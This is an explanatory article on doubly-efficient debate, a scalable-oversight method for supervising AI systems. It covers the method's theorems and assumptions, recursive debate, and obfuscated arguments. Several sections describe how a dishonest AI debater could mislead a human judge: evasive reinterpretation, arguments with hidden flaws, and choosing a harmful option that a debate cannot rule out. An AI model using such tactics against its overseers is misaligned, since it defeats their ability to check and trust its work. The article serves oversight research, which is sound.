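# Doubly-efficient debate: what its guarantees assume and what trained AI debaters can do

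## What doubly-efficient debate proves

Doubly-efficient debate is a procedure for checking an AI system's work when it is too long for a person to read. One AI system, debater A, defends an answer and writes out all the reasoning behind it. Another, debater B, disputes the answer and picks out one step as wrong, and a human then checks only that step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), from Google DeepMind, introduced the procedure and proved that the debater on the correct side can win using roughly as much computation as it takes to solve the problem.

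Doubly-efficient debate belongs to scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge directly. Developers train language models partly on human ratings, in which a person compares two outputs and picks the better one. This is manageable for a paragraph but much harder for a long contract, where a misplaced comma can cost a company millions and a lawyer would have to read every line to grade a single training example. The follow-up post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted state laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, unnoticed by the legislators who passed them. A debate would add an equally competent opponent to look for such phrases.

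### The 2018 proposal and its unlimited debaters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on a zero-sum game. Two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. For example, if the question is where to go on holiday, the first debater might say Alaska and the second Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the one branch that two strong opponents chose to argue about, not the whole tree of reasons for and against each destination, and takes the outcome there as evidence about the rest.

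All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call an empirical bet, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their one small experiment, two search programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six pixels revealed, the classifier chose the true digit on 88.9% of images, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. The search programs had full access to the classifier, so the experiment shows what near-perfect play achieves but not whether a learning system would play that well.

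To study what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the debaters play perfectly, this judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. For example, suppose debater A states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and debater B says which. They keep splitting the disputed half until they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For numbers of up to 200 binary digits, this takes about 200 rounds.

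But debater A must know the count. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite needs on the order of 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of n binary digits. At 200 digits, that is 2^100 steps, more than any computer could perform, so an honest strategy exists in this game but nobody could carry it out. The theory also doesn't establish who wins when both debaters have limited computing power, and lying might well be easier than being honest in that case.

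### Putting honesty on a budget

The 2023 model keeps the same game but changes the limits on the participants' resources. The honest debater, who argues for the correct answer using the protocol's prescribed strategy, now has to win in polynomial time. The dishonest debater may still use unlimited computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also count how often the judge has to consult a person, and want that number to stay small as the problem grows. "Doubly" refers to the honest debater and the judge, who must both be efficient.

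A task in this model is a program M that takes an input x and outputs yes or no. M can be thought of as a set of instructions in ordinary language. Some instructions are mechanical, but others call for human opinion, and for these the program consults a *human-judgement oracle*, a black box that returns the human answer to any yes-or-no question in a single step. A debater consults the oracle by using its training to predict what a person would say, and it is free to misreport that prediction. The judge consults the oracle by asking an actual person, and only these questions count as human labour.

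The *transcript* is the full record of the program's run, with one entry per step and the final answer last. Each entry depends on the earlier entries that the program reads to produce it. A mechanical step depends on only a few entries, but a question to the oracle may depend on all the text that a person needs to answer it.

A successful protocol is complete and sound. *Completeness* means that if the correct answer is yes, an honest debater A gets the judge to accept it with high probability, whatever debater B does. *Soundness* means that if the correct answer is no, an honest debater B keeps the probability of acceptance low, whatever debater A does. When human answers are fixed and nothing is random, these probabilities become one and zero.

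The last ingredient, *cross-examination*, came from experiments with human debaters. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, describes debates between people over tricky physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. Dishonest debaters evaded challenges by pretending not to understand a question or by reinterpreting their earlier words. Each side was therefore allowed to question copies of its opponent that could not communicate with one another. A liar who had fixed every detail in advance had then committed to a specific flaw that the opponent could attack, and a liar who had not would give contradictory answers. People can only imitate this procedure, but it is easy with a language model, because the same model can be asked again with the debate so far deleted from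 its input. In the formal definition of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, cross-examination also lets the judge look up single entries of the transcript without reading the whole, and this permission is the important one for the basic protocol.

### Checking one step in a million

The protocol itself is short.

1. Debater A writes out a transcript of M running on x, ending in yes.
2. Debater B names one step that it says is wrong, together with the earlier entries on which that step depends.
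3. The judge reads those entries and checks whether the step follows from them, asking a human if the step calls for human judgement. If the step is right, A wins. If it is wrong, B wins.

The rest of the proof is short. If the correct answer is yes, debater A runs the program once and records each step, so every entry is correct and no accusation can succeed. If the correct answer is no, a lying A must still submit a transcript that ends in yes, so the transcript must differ from the true run somewhere. Debater B also runs the program and finds the first entry where the two records differ. Everything before that entry is correct, so the entry cannot follow from the earlier ones, and the judge can confirm this by checking it against the few earlier entries it depends on. Every transcript with the wrong ending contains such an entry, however clever A is and however long it had to prepare.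 The judge needs B to locate the error because a judge who checked one random step out of a million would have only a one-in-a-million chance of finding a single false one.

The theorem, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) give it in the conference version of the same paper, covers every class of yes-or-no problems that some program M can decide in time T with oracle questions of length l. For each such class there is a debate protocol with cross-examination that always reaches the correct answer if the honest debater plays as prescribed, with these costs:

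- the honest debater runs in time O(T log T);
- the judge runs in time O(l log T);
- the judge puts O(1) questions to the human-judgement oracle.

T is the number of steps in the program's run, which is also the length of the transcript, and l is the length of one question to a human, including the material needed to answer it. The notation O(…) means "at most a fixed multiple of", where the multiple does not depend on T or l. The factor log T is roughly the number of binary digits needed to write a step's position, and it appears because every participant has to track their place in the transcript. O(1) means a fixed number, and in this protocol the judge asks at most one question.

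For a transcript of a million steps, log T is about 20. The honest debater needs a small multiple of 20 million basic operations, compared with the program's own million steps. If a question to a human is 10,000 symbols long, the judge needs around 200,000 basic operations, which ordinary software can do almost instantly. For a billion steps, log T rises only to 30, and the human still answers one question.

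Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a meta-analysis on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The program is the researcher's plan. The first step is to search the literature. The second is to exclude every study with a clear methodological flaw and keep only randomised controlled trials that measured final-exam performance after at least six weeks. The third is to pool the results with a random-effects model and use a meta-regression to find out why the studies differ. Searching and calculating are largely mechanical, but whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of opinion, so that question goes to the oracle.

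Suppose the whole plan takes a million steps, and 50,000 of them are opinions of this sort. If people had to confirm each one, at five minutes apiece, grading a single answer would take them more than 4,000 hours. In the debate, A claims that caffeine helps and records in its transcript that a certain trial has no clear flaw. But a third of the control group dropped out, and the trial's report ignores them. B has run the same plan and predicts that a person would call this a clear flaw, so it names the step and the relevant passages of the report. One rater reads those passages and agrees, so A loses. If B had challenged a sound step, the rater would have found no clear flaw and B would have lost.

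The deterministic theorem's guarantee covers only an honest debater who makes no mistakes. In the example, debater A can be right about caffeine and still lose, because B needs only one false entry to win. With an independent error rate of one in a million per step, A would produce an error-free million-step transcript only about 37% of the time.

Without cross-examination, the human still answers only a fixed number of questions, but the judge does more work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a version in which A gives a complete snapshot of the program's memory at the halfway point, B says which half is faulty, and they repeat the process on that half. Twenty rounds reduce a million steps to one. The judge must check a snapshot in every round, which takes O(S log T) time in total, where S is the size of the memory and T is the number of steps. In the meta-analysis, a snapshot could hold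 notes on every study.

The theorem has two extensions. The first accounts for disagreement among people by letting the oracle answer at random, as if each question went to a randomly chosen person. Debater A then states probabilities, for instance a 3/4 chance that a rater would call a trial flawed, and if B objects, the judge polls raters and compares their verdicts with that figure. This version works well only for programs whose outcome barely changes when these probabilities change slightly, and it gives the honest side a win probability of at least 3/5 instead of certainty. In the second extension, no plan is given in advance. The researcher asks only the question about caffeine, and A must supply a plan with a justification for each part. The plan and its justification form a *witness*, which can be checked even if it was hard to find, and the debate proceeds over the steps of checking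 it. The time bounds for this version exclude the time the honest debater needs to find the witness.

### A strategy that exists

Each input defines a game between A and B, and the theorem shows that the player on the correct side has a strategy that beats every possible opponent and takes a feasible amount of computation. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, call honesty a dominant strategy under guarantees of this kind, meaning that it is the best policy whatever the other side does. They also note that doubly-efficient debate works for debaters with limited computing power but solves a narrower class of problems than earlier debate protocols did. There is little reason to doubt the mathematics, since the deterministic proof is short enough to follow by hand, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked a slightly altered form of the extension to uncertain answers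 in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof.

These proofs do not establish how a trained model will behave. The plan is to train A and B by self-play, with the judge's verdict as the reward and real people answering the judge's questions. After training, people no longer answer these questions, and users trust A's output unless B objects. Training makes many small adjustments towards whatever wins, so it might settle on something other than the honest strategy, or produce a B that misses flaws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore write that "if training succeeds" the result should be a model that can argue honestly for the correct answer. They have removed one cause of failure, a game in which honest play takes so much computation that lying is the only practical way to win.

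Getting from the theorem to a trustworthy system requires four assumptions. First, there must be a written argument for the answer that is short enough for an AI to produce and has steps a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* acknowledges that such an argument may be far too long, and natural ways of shortening it allow obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate. Second, the debaters must accurately predict human judgement on any question that comes up, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit "may attribute too much power to these systems". Third, the judge must be reliable, including on the questions where people tend to go wrong and towards which a liar would steer the debate. Fourth, training must find the honest strategy.

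## Arguments that must be written out in steps people can check

The theorems about doubly-efficient debate assume that the honest debater can, with the computation available to it, write out a complete argument for its answer that careful people could check from beginning to end. Nobody makes the full check, but it must be possible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) call this "a key requirement, and limitation". The debaters' reasoning, however extensive, must be written out so that "careful human analysis could have been used to judge that the reasoning was correct".

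Debater B has to do much the same work. It writes down only the position of one step, but to find a false entry it has to run the whole program M itself.

Later research has reduced the judge's work but not the debaters'. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted the bits a judge has to read to reach the right verdict when the debaters have unlimited computing power. They describe a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. Debater A writes down the output of every gate, and B names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads that gate's number and three more bits, its claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit of about a billion gates, the judge reads 33 bits, but A still has to write down a billion. Their definition sets no limit on the length of the debate. They prove that about 2^q rounds are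 enough if the judge reads q bits, which for 33 bits is more than eight billion rounds.

### Procedures, witnesses and bare intuition

How hard the requirement is to meet depends on how the AI came by its answer.

Writing out an argument in steps people can check is easiest when the AI follows a known procedure. In the caffeine meta-analysis, the researcher supplies the plan and the AI only has to record its work as it carries the plan out, so an honest AI does little more work than the task itself requires.

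Many good answers don't come from a procedure, though. An AI might suggest, without being able to explain why, that 8,051 equals 83 times 97. Anyone can check this by multiplying. The pair of factors is a witness, and the witness theorems in the 2023 paper cover every case of this kind, including those where the justification is very long and calls for human opinion at many points. The theorems don't depend on how A found the witness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe such problems as arguably the most important for safety, because they include the case where an AI proposes a plan and then argues at length that it will have the desired outcome.

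The theorems don't cover an answer that comes from intuition and has no justification that can be written out within the debaters' compute limits. Suppose A is right but can't show it. Any justification it makes up will contain a step that doesn't hold, B will point to that step, and A will lose. The debate is still sound, because false claims fail, but it also rejects A's true claim. Training on such verdicts would push A towards answers it can defend and away from correct answers it can't. In 2018, Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters would be about as strong as AI systems trained with no safety measures, so that safe methods could compete with unsafe ones. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't fulfil that hope where an AI's intuition goes well beyond what it can explain.

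Later protocols still need a checkable argument. The main results of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) focus on questions where the correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that someone with access to human judgement could check within a set time. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that it may be impossible to tell beforehand which questions these are. It adds that where no perfect answer exists, current theorems guarantee nothing and "the debate could output anything".

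### Contracts, code, Go and translation

Whether a contract meets the requirement depends on what the researcher asks A to prove. Showing that each clause does its job is feasible. The drafter can explain what each clause is for, how a court would probably read it and which other clauses it affects. The explanation might be many times longer than the contract, but an AI could write it. Showing that no combination of clauses does harm may not be feasible. One passage is enough to show a person a loophole, but an argument that there is no loophole has to cover every way the clauses might interact. A contract with 1,000 clauses has 499,500 pairs of clauses and about 166 million sets of three, and a drafter who wanted to hide a power would have good reason to spread it over several clauses.

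Large changes to software raise the same problem. In the paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider an AI that writes long, complex pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that another programmer reviews before anyone adopts them. Under doubly-efficient debate, the AI would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. They call this "a significant sacrifice". Unlike a contract, code can be run, but a test shows what happens on one input, and the documentation has to explain why the code also works on all the inputs that nobody tested. This is a reasonable demand for a change of twenty lines, but for a change that touches hundreds of files, writing the documentation could take far more work than writing the code.

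In Go, the full argument for who is winning a game is too long to write out. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, can estimate who is winning from a given position. As Irving and colleagues point out, people can't judge one of its moves directly unless they play about as well as it does. A proof that Black wins must include a good answer to every reply White could make at every turn. With 100 moves left and only ten replies worth considering at each of White's turns, there are 10^50 lines of play. But if a small fight in one corner ends after three moves by each side, the same assumption gives only 1,000 lines, and A could write them all down.

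The 2018 form of debate handles the whole board by having two copies of AlphaZero play each other until the game ends and even a novice can see who has the higher score. This takes 100 moves and doesn't require a proof. However, the result of one game is only evidence about the position, and it's good evidence only if both sides play well.

In translation, a debater might also have no way to write an argument of the right kind, even if one exists. Programs usually learn to translate from parallel texts, in which the same sentences appear in two languages. *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (2018) proposed a model that learns without any. It takes sentences from separate collections in the two languages, maps them into one shared space of features, and learns to reconstruct sentences in both languages from that space. A much stronger model might learn in this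 way to translate a language that nobody else can read. In a debate about the translation, A might say that a word means "debt" and B that it means "promise". The evidence for "debt" would be a faint pattern across a huge number of sentences. Each sentence would support it only slightly, and only if the words around it also mean what A says they mean, which B can dispute just as easily. A may also be unable to cite the sentences, because training teaches a model to translate without giving it an index of the texts it learned from.

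A reader commenting on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that lying would be hard here too, because a false translation would probably contradict itself before long. That might help expose a dishonest A, but it doesn't give an honest A anything to put in a transcript.

### The argument need not be the model's own reasoning

A doesn't have to report how it really reached its answer, which would be a far stricter requirement. The judge looks only at the transcript, so what happened inside A's network doesn't affect the verdict, and the proof of the theorem doesn't involve it. An AI that guessed the factors of 8,051 and an AI that tried every prime in turn can submit the same witness and win.

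Irving and colleagues stress that debate places no restriction on the structure of the debaters. They again compare debate to Go, where the networks that choose the moves are built quite differently from the tree of possible games. This freedom lets debate work with whatever kind of AI turns out to be most capable. It also addresses the worry that a model's explanation might be a rationalisation after the fact. If the question is whether 8,051 is prime, an explanation that survives checking proves the answer, even if the model came up with it afterwards.

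The 2023 paper describes its protocols as a type of process-based feedback, in which people reward an AI for its reasoning as well as its final result. However, the judge would be endorsing the AI's written reasoning, which may be entirely different from what the network did to reach its answer.

When many answers are acceptable, a debate about whether A's answer is correct gives no information about why A chose it. Suppose that ten drafts of a contract all satisfy the researcher's instructions and A could defend any of them. A could pick one that causes harm or leaves an opening for later misbehaviour, and B can object to that choice only if the instructions rule it out. AISI lists this among its open problems under the name of exploitable search.

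### Whether a human version always exists

One objection to the approach is that some of the things an AI does may have no version that humans can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* answers this with the extended Church-Turing thesis. According to this thesis, a Turing machine, a very simple idealised computer, can imitate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. A computation that takes n steps would then take the Turing machine at most about some fixed power of n steps.

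1. Whatever the AI does to reach its answer is a computation.
2. Human judgement is also a computation.
3. Any computation can imitate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown.
4. Therefore the human way of doing what the AI does takes at most polynomially more steps than the AI's way.

The first premise is safe to assume for language models, which run on ordinary chips and produce each word by adding and multiplying numbers. The second is controversial as a claim about minds, but the defence requires only that people can imitate the AI, which they can do by following the steps of a Turing machine, given enough paper and patience. The third premise is a slight rewording of the thesis itself, which is an unproven conjecture. Quantum computers may be an exception to it, but that doesn't affect models that run on ordinary chips.

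Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion gives less than the theorems need. A person can check any addition or multiplication, so the network's entire calculation could serve as a transcript. But checking it would only establish that the network outputs "debt", not that the word means "debt". For that, people would need grounds for trusting the network's intuition, and when the skill came from training, those grounds are in the training data. The thesis therefore guarantees a transcript of the calculation, but not an argument that the answer is right. This distinction helps to explain a passage in the 2023 paper that otherwise seems to conflict with the defence, in which Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow that very powerful AI systems may perform polynomial-time computations that have no human-verifiable transcript of polynomial length.

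The defence also comes with the concession that "polynomial" includes powers far too large to be of any use. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a slowdown of n^100, which would make the human version impossible to produce even if the AI's own version were short. Much smaller powers can also cause trouble. If an AI needs a million steps and the human version needs the cube of that, the human version has 10^18 steps and would take a computer more than thirty years to write at a billion steps per second. The post also considers a human version about as long as all the text on which a language model was trained, while the model uses shortcuts learned in training and needs only a tiny fraction of the steps. The theorem still applies, but the honest debater could never finish writing the argument.

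### A second oracle for the AI's intuition

Debaters can write much less if they point to where they disagree. *Debate is efficient with your time* gives a simple example, using the same kind of circuit as before. One debater claims that the circuit's final output is 0, and the other claims that it is 1. If the last gate is an AND gate, it outputs 0 only when at least one of its inputs is 0, so the debater who claims 0 points to such an input. If an OR gate produced that input, the debater who claims 1 points to one of the OR gate's inputs that is 1. They continue down the circuit until they reach a bit of the original question, which the judge can look up. For a circuit of a billion gates in 40 layers, the debate is 40 bits long, and the judge reads 41 bits. But the debaters must know the value of every gate they might point to, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that they do.

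*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* tries to account for such knowledge more realistically. The extended model keeps the human-judgement oracle, H, and adds an oracle, D, for the AI's learned heuristics. Both can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". D can answer every question that H can, and some that H can't. A debater can consult D in a single step. For example, D might immediately answer whether a particular clause conflicts with state law, a question that would take a lawyer a day in the library.

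If D could be anything, a judge with access only to H could not supervise it. So the post requires that some program using only H can reproduce D's answer to any question z. The program takes roughly c(|z|) steps, where |z| is the length of the question and the function c measures how much work it takes to spell out the AI's intuition. In the legal example, the program would be the lawyer's day in the library, broken down into steps.

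The condition assumes that whenever D gives an answer, the long human procedure would give the same one, so D's intuition is a reliable shortcut. It also excludes any intuition that has no human version. The extended model therefore addresses only the problem of length, where a human version exists but is too long to write down. AISI's list of problems includes a related approach to understanding AI systems, which treats a model as a small, well-understood circuit that calls on heuristic functions nobody fully understands. This approach is meant to help show when particular safety tools can be trusted.

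### Two levels of argument

With two oracles, A no longer has to write out everything in steps people can check. It can first give a short argument that relies on D and then spell out only the part that B disputes. The simplest version has two levels.

1. A writes out a transcript of the program, using D's answers wherever the program calls for them.
2. B names one entry that it says is wrong.
3. If the entry is an answer from D, A writes out the human version of that answer, step by step.
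4. B names one step of this second transcript.
5. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

Suppose the first transcript has 10,000 steps, and each is a heuristic judgement that takes 10,000 steps to spell out for a human. A complete argument that a human could check would have 100 million steps. In the two-level debate, A writes 10,000 steps at the top level and another 10,000 to spell out the one step that B challenges, for a total of 20,000. At an average of 50 words per step, the debate would take one million words and the complete argument would take five billion.

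In general, two levels reduce t² steps to 2t, and more levels reduce the count further. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* assumes a series of increasingly powerful oracles, starting with H, where a short program can reproduce each later oracle's answers by consulting the one just below it. With k levels, A writes about k × t steps instead of the t^k in the complete argument. For three levels of 10,000 steps each, that is about 30,000 steps instead of a trillion. This method is called *recursive debate*. A never works through the other 9,999 human versions, whereas the honest debater in the halving protocol described earlier still has to run the entire program.

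Recursion makes even the Go example manageable in theory. Suppose each oracle judges positions one move further from the end of the game than the oracle below it does. To defend the claim that Black is winning, A names Black's best move, then lists White's ten replies with a verdict on each, and B chooses which verdict to dispute. Over 100 moves, A writes about 550 entries instead of the 10^50 lines of play in the full proof. But the oracles would have to be right about every position that came up, and AlphaZero is not that accurate.

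Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a pull request to illustrate how this could work in practice. The reviewing AI says that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coding AI traces the function through that input to show that the value is right. The reviewer objects to one step of the trace, where the code calls a library (a collection of ready-made functions), and says that the library doesn't behave as the coding AI claims. The coding AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A person can look up the version number in a minute or so without having read the pull request, and the coding AI has had to explain only one function on one input.

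Doubly-efficient debate would require the coding AI to answer in advance all of these objections and any others a reviewer might raise. AISI considers all existing debate protocols "insufficient in at least some way", and for doubly-efficient debate, the amount of writing required is a large part of the reason. In most tasks for which people want strong AI systems, the AI can reach an answer far more quickly than anyone could justify it. Recursion would let people use debate to supervise these tasks with close to the amount of work that the AI's own short argument takes, provided that B can tell which of the AI's heuristic judgements is false. A dishonest A can sometimes make that impossible.

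## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate

Recursive debate follows only one subclaim at each level, so debater B has to know which subclaim leads to the error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano found from debates between people that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the mistake.

### Debates about icebergs and trains

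The debaters were researchers and contractors who knew some physics. One defended the right answer to a tricky problem and the other defended a wrong one. The problems concerned icebergs floating in water, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The judges were lay people recruited online through Positly, and the gap in knowledge between debaters and judges stood in for the gap between a powerful AI system and its human supervisor. Many of the first judges were inattentive or reasoned badly, so the team began screening judges with a short test of critical reasoning, on which they had to get all five questions right. Judges also had to get at least one easy physics problem wrong, to ensure that the debate problems were hard for them.

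In an April 2021 interview for the AXRP podcast, Barnes told Daniel Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work. People played to win, and the team changed the rules whenever the dishonest side found a trick.

To stop dishonest debaters from evading criticism, the team made each side list its claims, and each round continued on a single claim and the objection to it. Dishonest debaters could then list claims that were each true but misleading together, so the team let their opponents argue about whether the claims favoured the answer. Cross-examination dealt with words that changed their meaning. In one debate, "the iceberg" meant the ice alone in one place, and the ice plus the air bubble inside it in another. A teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed statement answered the questions, standing in for a copy of the debater.

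Someone also had to decide which claim to pursue. A judge who knows no physics can only guess, and if the choice went to a random debater each time, the dishonest one could keep returning to the same question and the debate might never end. The team therefore deducted a small part of a debater's score each time it chose. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can choose several times and still gain points overall by exposing it, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points because there is no flaw to find.

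Judging the debaters' probability claims needed a separate rule. Suppose a statement has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. The team switched to a scoring rule based on how strongly the outcome favours one debater's figure over the other's. With a logarithmic rule of this kind, over 100 such statements the dishonest debater gains about 2 points from the 98 that are true and loses about 10.6 from the two that are false.

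The last change concerned claims that depend on each other. A dishonest debater supports its answer with two claims, and the honest debater knows that they can't both be true but not which is false. If the honest debater gives each a probability of 50%, it seems to allow that both might be true. The team therefore let it state the probability of the second claim assuming the first is true, which here is zero. This lets the honest debater express that there is a flaw, but the debate still has to continue into one of the two claims, and the honest debater doesn't know which to choose.

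Barnes and Christiano found no rule that solved this problem. As far as they could tell, a debater could build such an argument for the wrong answer to every physics problem they had studied. They drew the arguments as trees, in which each claim branches into the subclaims that support it, and saw no easy way to find the mistake without looking at every claim. Honest arguments were also unwieldy. Two had around 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out, and the biggest disagreement at the bottom was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

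Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't robustly shown that people can write arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that someone with practice could become good at it. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

### What makes an argument obfuscated

An obfuscated argument is a large argument for a conclusion that both debaters know is false. Only a few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which. The most the honest debater can truthfully say about any single step is that it has a small chance of being wrong.

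The judge can't reject every argument whose critic claims there is a flaw somewhere but can't find it, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a correct argument. Either way, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other disputes, and almost any step the judge checks will be right. If the judge sides with the critic, no long honest argument can win, but if the judge sides with the debater who made the argument, a liar can get almost anything accepted. For an argument to count as obfuscated, Barnes and Christiano also require that the honest debater be unable to convince the judge that a flaw, if there were one, would be easy to find.

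Length alone doesn't make an argument obfuscated, because B can defeat an argument of a million steps if it knows which step is wrong. It also doesn't matter much if the argument as a whole confuses the judge, who only has to understand the final step. Ambiguity is a separate problem, which cross-examination addresses.

A could also know where the flaw is and hide it from B. When a reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post about a later protocol, asked about this, Irving answered that debate needs B to know what A knows. He hopes to ensure this by using the same model, or very similar ones, for both debaters and letting B see A's context or its thoughts. If A is a much stronger model, it might make arguments that B can't answer. Obfuscation, by contrast, can occur even when the two debaters are identical.

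The problem arises only when a few errors can overturn the argument. Li and colleagues imagine a claim that is true if a majority of 99 published papers support it, and a debater who says that exactly 50 of them do. One bad paper among the 50 would reverse the majority, so the other debater, B, has to check them all. A single error also overturns any argument in which every step must hold.

Barnes and Christiano show that in formal logic anyone can construct such an argument for any false claim F. Debater A picks an unrelated statement P that nobody can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. A then claims that P is true and that P implies F. Since F is false, exactly one of these claims is false. If P is true, the implication is false, and if P is false, the first claim is false. To defend P, A picks another uncertain statement Q and claims that Q implies P, and that "Q implies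 P" implies P. A defends the implication from P to F in the same way with a third statement. Exactly one of the resulting four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After 20 rounds there are more than a million claims, and still only one is false.

No judge would mistake that for normal reasoning, so Barnes and Christiano also describe a version in ordinary language. The debater picks a subclaim that is related to the question, sounds like something an honest debater would say, and would help support the answer. The subclaim should be one that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it, then does the same for the next claim. Eventually, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions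 to support its answer easily.

### Looking for a factor

The standard example comes from number theory. Suppose A claims that 10,403 is prime, when it equals 101 × 103. A number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, which here is just under 102, so only the 100 candidates from 2 to 101 matter. A divides them into ten equal intervals, from 2 to 11 up to 92 to 101, and claims that each contains no factor. Only the last claim is false. B can try all 100 candidates in a fraction of a second, so it picks the last interval. A splits this into ten single numbers, B picks 101, and the judge checks it with one division.

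B can also tell that 10,403 isn't prime without finding a factor. If an odd number n is prime, dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 10,403, the remainder is 9,296. A computer can run the Miller-Rabin test, a more reliable version of this idea, very quickly even on numbers with hundreds of digits. But B can't tell from the remainder which interval contains a factor.

The debaters can have only this second kind of knowledge about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has been able to find. There are about 10^308 candidate factors up to its square root. A claims that RSA-2048 is prime, divides the candidates into ten intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. It sets the boundaries so that each interval seems equally likely to contain one. Both debaters can run the Miller-Rabin test, so both know that exactly one of the ten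 claims is false. But if B could reliably tell which claim was false at every level, it could use the debate to factor RSA-2048. The security of RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to factor such numbers efficiently.

B therefore has to guess. If one of q subclaims is false, B has a 1 in q chance of choosing it. B has to choose correctly at each of d levels, so its chance of reaching the flaw is 1 in q^d. For ten subclaims and six levels, that is one in a million. To have an even chance of catching A, the judge would need to run the debate about 690,000 times with independent guesses. Splitting the candidates for RSA-2048 down to single numbers takes around 300 levels, so the chance is negligible. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also concludes that B can do no better than guess at random.

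If every way of breaking down a claim requires all q subclaims to hold, a theorem of Li and colleagues implies that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can find the flaw with many fewer than q^d questions. To do better, the debaters would have to exploit the structure of the problem.

There is such a structure for RSA-2048. B can show the result of a primality test and a proof that the test works. A might answer that the proof contains a mistake that A can't find. But the proof is short, and B may be able to convince the judge that a mistake in it would be much easier to find than a factor of a 617-digit number. So Barnes and Christiano don't think factoring would be a real problem for debate. They are more worried about the physics arguments, where honest and dishonest trees looked alike. They also point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs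 for years.

### How the 2023 protocol avoids the problem

In doubly-efficient debate, A has to write out every division and can't make a claim about an interval and leave the details for later. For RSA-2048, writing out every division would take 10^308 entries, so A can't make the argument at all. Any transcript that A can finish, B can check by running the program itself. The halving version looks recursive but is safe for the same reason. In their later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the 2023 solution as "doing away with recursion entirely".

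The 2020 work had already pointed to this limit. A reader of *Debate update* suggested that both sides write out their full arguments in advance, so that the honest debater could quote an unsupported passage from the opponent's argument. The reply was that this works only if the whole argument is short enough to write down. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could settle questions whose full arguments are exponentially long, but they concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish only what lies in MA, the class of problems where a fast randomised procedure can check a written proof of moderate length. The most general theorem in the 2023 paper covers exactly this class, with human judgement added as an oracle.

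The problem returns when A may rely on D, the oracle for the AI's learned heuristics. D can answer "I don't know", and A can lie about this. In the two-level debate described earlier, A's first transcript might contain 10,000 queries to D. Suppose D has no answer to any of them, and A fills in 10,000 confident answers, one of which is false. B can't find the false one by querying D, so it has to spell out the human version of every answer, which eliminates the saving from recursion.

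Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this problem open in their 2023 paper. They note that in the 2018 game a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument that would take exponential time to refute. They ask whether a model between that game and their own could always give the honest side an efficient strategy without requiring a complete transcript of moderate length.

### Questions with a hidden answer

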